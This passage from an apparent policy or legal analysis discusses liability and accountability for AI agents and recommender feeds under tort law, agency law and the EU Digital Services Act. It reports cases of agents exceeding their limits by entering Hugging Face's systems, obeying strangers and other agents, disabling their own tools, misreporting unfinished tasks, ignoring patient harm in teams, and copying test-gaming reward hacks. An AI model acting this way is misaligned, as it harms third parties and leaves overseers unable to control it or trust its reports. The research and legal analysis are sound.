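These incidents bear on Just and Latzer's description of an algorithm's scope of action as "pre-defined – but barely controllable". A feed may choose badly among posts, but it stays within the range its operator gave it. OpenAI's agents broke out of their range. Anthropic, however, never stated in its prompts which systems were off limits, so the range was much wider than anyone at the company realised. If delegated agency means choosing within limits that someone else has set, OpenAI's agents exceeded their delegation, and calling them delegates does not explain who should answer for what they did outside those limits.

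### Agents that take orders from strangers

Both companies were testing models for dangerous skills. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. They gave six AI agents email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

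Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. During a dispute about keeping a secret, one agent had no tool for deleting a message, so it disabled its own email program and did not properly check whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

False reports are a particular problem for accountability because an owner who is asked by a forum what happened will probably begin with the agent's own account. Shapira and colleagues judge that their agents could carry out limited tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back. A human assistant who is unsure whether to pay a £60 deposit can ring the patient, and much of the law on acting for others is based on the assumption that people will check in this way.

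The study shows that such failures happen but doesn't show how often, because the researchers were looking for them and published the most telling cases. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge emails. People started most of the agents' actions, so the agents were less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests.

### Teams in which nobody checks

When several agents share a task, each may leave the overall result to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging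 one cost $500. Of the 100 patients used to test the programs, 28 had sepsis, so a program that met the safety goal had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to miss. Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of single agents, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the other two models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or of a team on different work.

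Team members were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as someone else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best approach was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

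Part of the gap reflects a different compromise, since a program that treats fewer patients also serves the other goal of saving money. But the instructions stated that a missed case was fatal, and the same model usually gave this more weight when working alone.

This is a version of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, with AI agents in place of people. When several human teams share the work, one of them can plead that it knew only its own part. The operator of a team of agents can't use that excuse for how the work is divided, because it wrote the roles and could have named a safety lead.

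Misconduct can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. Only code written to fool the test could pass it, and the instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The figures below come mostly from one OpenAI model.

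| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed other agents a method that passed the test. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. Three rounds after the first measurement, 30 per cent of agents were cheating in networks without warnings and 12 per cent in networks with them.

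Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a new agent took over with only written notes, so an operator might limit the damage by replacing its agents between tasks.

Models also differ in how readily they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model did. Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and every problem had a test that honest work could not pass, so the 94 per cent figure does not show how often models cheat in everyday use. But the impossible problems and the messages between agents resemble what happened at OpenAI. An operator that tests only a single copy of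 a model, then runs hundreds of copies that read one another's work, will now find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the result.

### "The machine did it by itself"

In 2022, before AI agents were common, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's real policy, which was on another page, did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. The decision does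 not bind any court, and Air Canada hardly developed its argument.

California has since abolished the defence. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that other people were at fault. Arguing that nobody could have foreseen what an unpredictable agent would do may therefore give a company much of the protection that the abolished defence would have given.

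Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson sees human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, Ferguson argued, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. This is right about a company that orders its agent to deceive customers, but it is less useful for the 2026 incidents, in which nobody told the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. The commission has nevertheless opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Consumer protection law suits such cases better than criminal law does, since a practice can be unfair even if nobody intended the harm.

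Even without the autonomy defence, a claimant has most of the case to prove. Moffatt, who had a screenshot of the chatbot's statement, had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was false and careless, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The doctor would have to prove that the patient's agent sent the email, that she lost patients because of it, and that the patient or the developer had done something wrong. To prove that last point, she might need records of what each of them had instructed the agent to do.

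Laws against hacking are harder still to apply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped for agents. The main American statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, but OpenAI intended to run a test, not to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents' written reasoning may look like intent, but Anthropic's change of mind shows that such text can be a poor guide. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, yet nobody would be liable under current law.

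### Treating the agent like an employee

Agency law already deals with people who act for others. A contract binds the principal if they authorised the agent to make it (actual authority) or gave the other side reason to think they had (apparent authority). The clinic could probably keep the £60 by arguing apparent authority, because the patient had connected a bank card to the agent and sent it to deal with clinics, and nothing about the booking looked odd.

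Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. A 2020 article by the legal scholar Anat Lior, one of the works that Raji and Bashir reviewed, applies this rule to AI by analogy. The rule is attractive because the doctor would not need to find a careless engineer.

But an employer's liability depends on the employee having done wrong, which often depends on what the employee knew, intended or should have noticed. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong, but it would then have to decide which human to imagine, as Königs pointed out about responsibility gaps. This would be difficult for the agent that accepted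 "GO" from another agent, because an employee who took orders from a stranger might have been acting outside the course of employment, and then the employer would not have to pay.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California avoided this problem by treating the software's vendor, Workday, as the agent. Because Workday is a company, the court did not have to ask what a program intended. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge let the main claims continue, reasoning that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. The court's reasoning relied on employment statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so the doctor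 could not use it against the company that built the patient's agent.

### Carelessness or a defective product

A court can decide a negligence claim without examining the agent's mind, because the test is whether the people around the agent took reasonable care. There is plenty to criticise in their conduct in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI did not run its monitors or pass on its early warning effectively, and Anthropic lists checks on internet access that it and Irregular could have made.

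Liability is harder to assign when a company has taken reasonable care and its agents still cause harm. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose a company's agents cause £1 million of harm to strangers every year. Monitoring that costs £300,000 would cut this to £200,000, so a careful company buys it. Preventing the rest would cost another £500,000, more than the harm itself, so reasonable care does not require it. The strangers bear the remaining £200,000 under negligence, but the company pays it under strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Strict liability therefore gives the company a reason to run fewer agents if they do not earn enough to cover the harm.

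The European Union has chosen strict liability for part of the problem. Under its new Product Liability Directive, makers must pay for harm caused by defects in products, including AI and other software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after release. If the technology makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant has shown that they are likely.

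None of this would have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never put on the market. Individuals can claim only for injury, including recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work, so the directive would not cover the doctor's lost income. In most member states, a maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of unpredictable agents are likely to try this defence.

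Even where the directive applies, courts may still have to consider fault when they decide whether an agent is defective. People know roughly how safe a kettle should be, but not how safe an agent should be when it can attempt almost anything a user asks. If judges set the standard by other developers' precautions, they will be applying a test very close to negligence. According to Stanciuc, a draft bill by the American congresswoman Lori Trahan would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose a narrower rule, under which developers are liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This rule would cover what happened to Hugging Face more directly than anything in the European directive, but it would not help the doctor.

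### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Three Harvard scholars, Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose varying the rule by type of system. Their "canine agentic framework", which Farrar describes, draws on medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
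| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: a freely copied open model that gives bad coding advice |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents without oversight |

AI agents can be compared to animals, which differ in who answers for the harm they do. A dog's owner corrects its mistakes and compensates the people it harms, and the owner of a pit bull is regulated more closely than the owner of a Pomeranian. Foxes have no owner, but society tolerates them. Medieval communities hunted down wolves because nobody could control them or be made to pay for the damage they did.

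The scheme usefully separates danger from ownership, which people often confuse when they call an agent "rogue". In the framework's own terms, the Hugging Face incident was an escaped pit bull, although Farrar herself presents it as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI owned the models and the computers they ran on, and it acknowledged its part the day after its investigators made the connection. If regulators classed every agent that escapes control as a wolf, an owner could avoid responsibility by losing control of its agent, which would reward the worst security.

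The main objection is that the law partly decides whether somebody can be made to answer for a system, so this is an odd starting point for deciding what the law should be. A dog also usually has one owner, whereas the patient's agent has a developer, perhaps a separate company that sells it, and a user who connected the bank card. The framework works well as a guide to where regulators should look first, but it does not divide liability among those three.

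### Duties and rights for the machine

The remaining proposals apply the law to the agent itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, and that the law should give such agents duties, though not necessarily rights. They worry that obedient agents would help with crimes that a human accomplice might refuse to take part in. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues give some support to this worry, since language models were more likely than people to obey instructions to cheat. Giving the agent legal duties would also close the gap in the employment analogy, because a court could find that the agent had broken the law and then make its principal pay.

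But an agent has no money to lose, so the duty has to work through training, and training may fail in a way that more knowledge of the law would not fix. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 correctly noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it was using was not real. One of OpenAI's agents described an attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal. Rules that agents must follow could still reduce harm, but someone else has to pay when agents break them.

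Legal personhood would let an agent own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The law already treats companies as persons without supposing that they have feelings, and an agent with its own funds could compensate people even if nobody could trace the harm to a particular developer or user. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also argue, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that AI systems that could own things and enforce contracts would have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them.

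More than 150 experts objected to the Parliament's suggestion in an open letter the following year, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. The danger is that a company would register a risky agent as a separate legal person with only £1,000 in assets, leaving victims to sue the agent instead of the company. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold more capital or carry insurance, but requiring the operator to insure would give victims the same fund and preserve their claim against the company. Personhood would offer victims more than this only if the agent had no operator to buy insurance, and such an agent is unlikely to have been registered as a legal person.

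## How can people be held to account for systems they do not fully control?

Besides compensation, an injured person such as the doctor may want to know why the feed showed a false rumour to half the town and what the company will do to stop it happening again. Accountability in Bovens's sense covers these questions because it requires the actor to answer to a forum. One can therefore test any arrangement by asking who must explain, to whom, on what evidence and with what consequence.

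### What an editor answers for

Newspapers can be held to account fairly well, although nobody at a newspaper controls every line. A Swedish newspaper must appoint a responsible editor, who alone is criminally liable for what it prints. The law treats this editor as having approved everything in the paper, including pages the editor never read. The rule is less harsh because the editor took the job knowing about it and can appoint people to check those pages.

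If a British newspaper had printed the rumour, the doctor could have asked the editor for a correction and then complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). Most national newspapers have joined IPSO, but some newspapers, including the *Guardian*, never did. IPSO can order a correction and decide where in the paper it appears. It can also fine publishers up to £1 million for serious and systematic failures, but it imposed no fines in its first ten years. A court could award the doctor damages, though suing would cost her far more than complaining.

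Evidence against a newspaper is easy to find because all its readers see the same page. With a feed, each patient saw the rumour at a different time and among different posts, and only the company knows how many people saw it. Holding the feed's operator to account therefore requires obtaining evidence as well as finding a forum.

### Publishing the criteria or the code

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count more than others. Platforms must also explain any way users can change those criteria. An earlier EU regulation, which Latzer and Just cite, required platforms from 2020 to give similar information to businesses that sell through them.

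The doctor could learn from such a statement that the feed favours posts people are likely to react to. The company would have explained its rule to everybody, but not how the rule led to the result in her case. If she found the statement uninformative, she could complain to a regulator, but she could not question the company herself.

Publishing a learning system's code, as X has done, gives outsiders more to examine but leaves out much of what determines a ranking. Suppose a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, as on X in August 2026. A clinic's notice has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10. In June the model predicts that a rumour has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.07 and comes second. By July the model has learned from a month of local arguments about doctors and puts the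 rumour's chance of a reply at 4 per cent. The rumour now scores 0.22 and comes first, although the code and the weights have not changed. To explain the change, an investigator would need the trained model, the data it learned from and a log of what people saw.

Saurwein, Just and Latzer (2015), in *Governance of algorithms*, compared five ways of reducing the risks of algorithmic selection: market forces, a company's own rules, industry self-regulation, co-regulation by industry and state, and direct state regulation. They argued that companies had hardly any incentive to disclose even their code voluntarily, because rivals could copy their algorithms and creators could manipulate them. X's releases show that at least one large company saw enough advantage in publishing. The prediction about manipulation has held up better, since a programmer soon turned X's code into a toolkit for improving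 draft posts.

### Making companies assess their own risks

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under article 34, they must assess at least once a year what serious risks their services create, for example to children, public health or elections, and how their recommender systems contribute. They must also do this before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing how their systems rank content.

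These duties suit systems whose individual results nobody can foresee. The company whose recommender harmed a 14-year-old girl could have measured how many teenagers received long runs of videos about self-harm, and tested whether limiting those runs would help.

The company explains itself mainly to the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Part of the evidence is the company's own assessment, so the company has a reason to write as little as possible. But in May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because its assessment was too vague. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Sarah K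 (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, adds that Temu had not examined whether its recommender system amplified illegal products. She writes for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, but her description of the fault matches the Commission's.

The Commission can also use a frank assessment. In November 2026 it told TikTok that the app's "For You" feed appeared to break the law by leading people into "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a process much like the one that harmed the girl, in which the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more someone interacts with them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments.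 The Commission complains that TikTok did not analyse them properly or set up adequate safeguards.

TikTok can still contest the finding. If it stands, a company that describes a danger but does too little about it will be in breach, as will a company like Temu that barely looks for dangers. The cheapest way to comply would then be to investigate the danger and act on the results, as the law intends. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case also matters for other large platforms with similar feeds.

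### Auditors and researchers

Article 37 requires the same large companies to pay an independent firm to audit their compliance every year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. Companies must publish the reports but may remove confidential passages.

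Many of the first audits, which companies published in late 2024, ended in a negative opinion. Failing a single obligation is enough to get one, so a company with poor paperwork can get the same overall opinion as one whose feed harms children. The conclusions on individual articles are more informative. Still, a positive conclusion on article 34 shows only that the auditor thought the company had assessed its risks diligently, and the company may do that and still run a harmful feed.

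The company also chooses and pays its auditor, whereas a newspaper does not pay the judge who hears a libel case against it. The law forbids fees that depend on the audit's result and restricts the other work an auditor can do for the same client, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

Researchers have no such fee to protect, but they need data, and article 40 gives them two ways to get it. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study the risks covered by article 34, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Other researchers who meet certain conditions can ask for data that is already publicly accessible on the platform, such as posts and share counts. The article also lets regulators demand data and require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.

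Researchers have struggled to get public data in practice. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures so burdensome that researchers often received partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The route to internal data is too new to judge by published research, but it matters more for accountability because public posts do not show who saw what. A browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used does not depend on platforms granting access, but it reaches only people willing to install it.

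### Three fines and several accusations

The table lists the main actions under the Digital Services Act against the companies discussed here, from the first fine in December 2025 to early December 2026.

| Date | Company | Main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers | €120 million fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding |
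| May 2026 | Temu | Inadequate risk assessment | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Too little done to prevent sales of illegal and unsafe products | €550 million fine |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in its feed | Preliminary finding |
| December 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

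The fines total €870 million, but the Commission imposed none of them for how a social media feed ranks posts. The Temu decision comes closest, because of the unexamined recommender. The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations* attributes the largest fine to goods that should not have been on sale. The actions that directly concern feeds are still accusations, including the one against Facebook and Instagram reported in MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). According to Martin, officials told journalists that the November finding against TikTok was EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

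After being fined, Temu also had to submit a plan by 28 August for remedying the breach. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that a board of national regulators then had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide. If Temu does not comply, the Commission can impose further payments until it does. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the accepted plan commits Temu to examining whether its recommenders spread illegal goods and measuring whether its countermeasures work. Temu has four months from October to produce an interim assessment. Temu can change its ranking in an afternoon, but by the time that assessment is due, more than two years will have passed since the one that the Commission found inadequate.

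MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that X also submitted a plan, which the Commission approved in July 2026. X is still contesting the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States government is joining the challenge. Foreign governments seldom support a newspaper's appeal against a fine. For global platforms, the dispute can extend to whether the forum may judge them at all.

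### A feed without profiling

Article 38 gives users some protection even if no regulator acts. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so if the girl had used it, what she watched would not have shaped her feed.

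Letting users switch feeds gives them a choice but holds nobody to account. The company does not have to explain anything to a user who switches, and the user can judge its conduct only by leaving the feed. The alternative feed may also have faults. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, showed users more untrustworthy content during the 2020 election experiment.

Saurwein and colleagues warned against expecting much from users' efforts to protect themselves, because ordinary users can hardly detect manipulation or bias and so have no reason to look for alternatives. They also expected services without personalisation to remain small, because these services are less useful and attract fewer users, which makes them even less attractive.

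The second expectation may be too pessimistic when the alternative is part of a service that people already use. About a quarter of the American participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used X's chronological feed before it began. They were volunteers on one platform in 2023, so that figure is a poor guide to how many Europeans switch feeds on TikTok or Instagram. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to publish how many users switch, which is surprising because nobody can judge whether article 38 works without knowing that number.

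Much depends on what happens when users do nothing. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of an unprofiled feed, because Facebook and Instagram had been switching them back to a profiled one. Even a lasting choice helps only those who make it. Suppose a recommender would seriously harm 100 of a million teenagers. If 5 per cent of the million switched it off, about 95 teenagers would still be harmed, assuming those who switched it off were as vulnerable on average as the rest. The number would be higher if the most vulnerable were the least likely to switch it off.

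### Signed limits for AI agents

Investigators may not even know who owns an AI agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system that ties each agent to its model, its usual behaviour, a cryptographic key and a record of who authorised it. The system is meant to stop owners from denying responsibility for what their agents did, and to stop agents from exceeding their budgets or acting after their authority has expired.

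Suppose the patient signs a digital record allowing an agent to book medical appointments and pay deposits of up to £100 in total, until 6 p.m. on 31 January. Ramil and colleagues designed their system for markets without a trusted intermediary, but the principle is easier to follow if a bank does the checking. The bank approves a payment only if the signature is genuine, the patient has not revoked the record, the payment is for a permitted purpose, the deadline has not passed, and

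amount already spent + new payment ≤ £100

| Date | Request | Already spent | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | £60 deposit at clinic A | £0 | Approves |
| 12 January | £60 deposit at clinic B | £60 | Refuses, because the total would be £120 |
| 15 January | £30 deposit at clinic C | £60 | Approves |
| 1 February | £10 deposit at clinic D | £90 | Refuses, because the record has expired |

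The bank has to keep the running total, because if the agent started two sub-agents and each checked its own copy of the £100 limit, both £60 deposits would go through. Alternatively, the agent could split the budget, giving £60 to one sub-agent and £40 to the other. The email to the walking club would need a separate check, because a bank does not see emails. For example, the patient's email provider could refuse to send messages to anyone except clinics.

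If somebody later disputes a payment, the patient cannot deny having authorised deposits of that size. If the bank had approved the request of 1 February, the record would show that the bank made the mistake. Such a record would also have been useful in the Hugging Face incident, where one agent treated another's "GO" as permission. Software that required a signed authorisation could have rejected the message regardless of how the receiving agent interpreted it.

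The record shows who authorised an action and within what limits, but not whether the action was sensible or whether the developer had tested the agent properly. It also does not help if a thief signs with the patient's key. Ramil and colleagues' proofs rest on stated assumptions about cryptography and the surrounding system, and they do not show how people would use the system. Many patients would probably accept whatever limits the developer suggested, as they accept terms and conditions. If those limits let the agent "manage my health affairs", the patient would have formally authorised almost anything, and would be in the position of Elish's safety driver, taking the blame for a system that someone else designed.

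Ferreira divides responsibility between the principal who signed the mandate and the agent's owner. The principal answers for the agent's behaviour while the mandate is in force, but every agent must also have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. If the patient revoked the record on 20 January, a faulty agent might keep sending requests until its owner switched it off. A regulator investigating the agent would therefore want the names of both the principal and the owner.

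### Industry rules and state rules

Companies could set up their own forums. Saurwein and colleagues listed ethics boards, ombudsmen and codes of conduct among the options, and expected companies that depend on consumers' goodwill to be more willing to adopt them than data brokers the public has never heard of. Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, fits that expectation. The board can overrule Meta's decisions to remove or keep particular posts, but its advice on general policy is not binding, and Meta funds the board and supplies much of its evidence. The board could order Meta to take down the rumour about the doctor, but it could not make Meta change a ranking that favours rumours.

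Saurwein and colleagues considered self-regulation across the whole field unlikely, because businesses as different as news, shopping and health use algorithmic selection, and many newcomers want to disrupt an industry rather than join its code of conduct. They concluded that minimum standards for everyone would have to come from legislation. Legislation has since set such standards for the largest platforms in Europe.

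Saurwein and colleagues were less hopeful about legislation. Rules against bias or the loss of human control seemed hard to write and hard to justify, since a state that prescribes an "objective" ranking is deciding what people should read. The Digital Services Act largely avoids this difficulty by leaving the ranking to companies and regulating how they look for and reduce risks. Companies assess themselves, private auditors check them and the Commission imposes fines, an arrangement that resembles the co-regulation Saurwein and colleagues had found almost nowhere in 2015. Because the rules are flexible, companies and regulators argue, often for years, over what counts as a reasonable measure.

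Their warning that the effects of regulation would also be hard to predict still applies. If TikTok responded to the Commission by showing fewer videos about sadness, it could also hide videos in which people describe how they recovered.

### Unfair or merely symbolic?

A company can fairly be held to account for the decisions it controls, even when it cannot fully control its system. It decides whether to release the system, how closely to monitor it and what to correct when something goes wrong. The Swedish editor is in a similar position, and also has to answer for every line. The Commission accused TikTok of failing to analyse a pattern that the company had partly recognised, not of failing to foresee one girl's injury.

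This answers the charge of unfairness as long as the duty is limited to reasonable measures. A company that tested its feed on teenagers' accounts, limited how many sad videos played in a row and checked the results should be able to defend itself even if a child still came to harm. If regulators treated every injury as proof of a bad assessment, they would in effect be imposing strict liability. Strict liability may be a good rule for compensation, but a finding of carelessness should depend on what the company did.

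The charge of symbolism is harder to answer, because companies can produce assessments, audits and plans without changing anything that users see. The Commission's December 2026 case against Meta gives the charge some support. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk reports. Meta has yet to answer the accusation, but if it is correct, the reports did little to protect the people who saw the advertisements.

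Fines can also be too small or too late. Suppose a harmful ranking brings in €100 million a year, and the Commission takes three years to impose a fine of €200 million. The company is €100 million better off than if it had changed the ranking at the start. The law allows a much larger fine, up to €6 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. Continuing payments may work better than a single fine, because the company pays for every further month of delay.

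Whether the duty to monitor and correct is real therefore depends on measuring what users see. TikTok could report how many accounts of under-18s receive more than, say, ten videos about sadness in an hour, before and after a change to the ranking. An auditor or vetted researcher could check the figures, and the Commission could reject a change that made no difference. Temu's plan includes similar measurements for illegal products. If its figures improve and outsiders can confirm them, the objection that the duty is only symbolic will be much weaker, at least for online shops.

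People like the doctor are less protected when a company's duty covers how it runs the system rather than each result. One false post in one town would hardly appear in an annual assessment of risks across the EU, so a company could satisfy articles 34 and 35 in the same month that it ruined her. She would have to report the post herself. The platform could then no longer claim that it did not know about the post, and would have to decide whether to remove it and tell her the decision, but she still might not find out why half the town had seen it.
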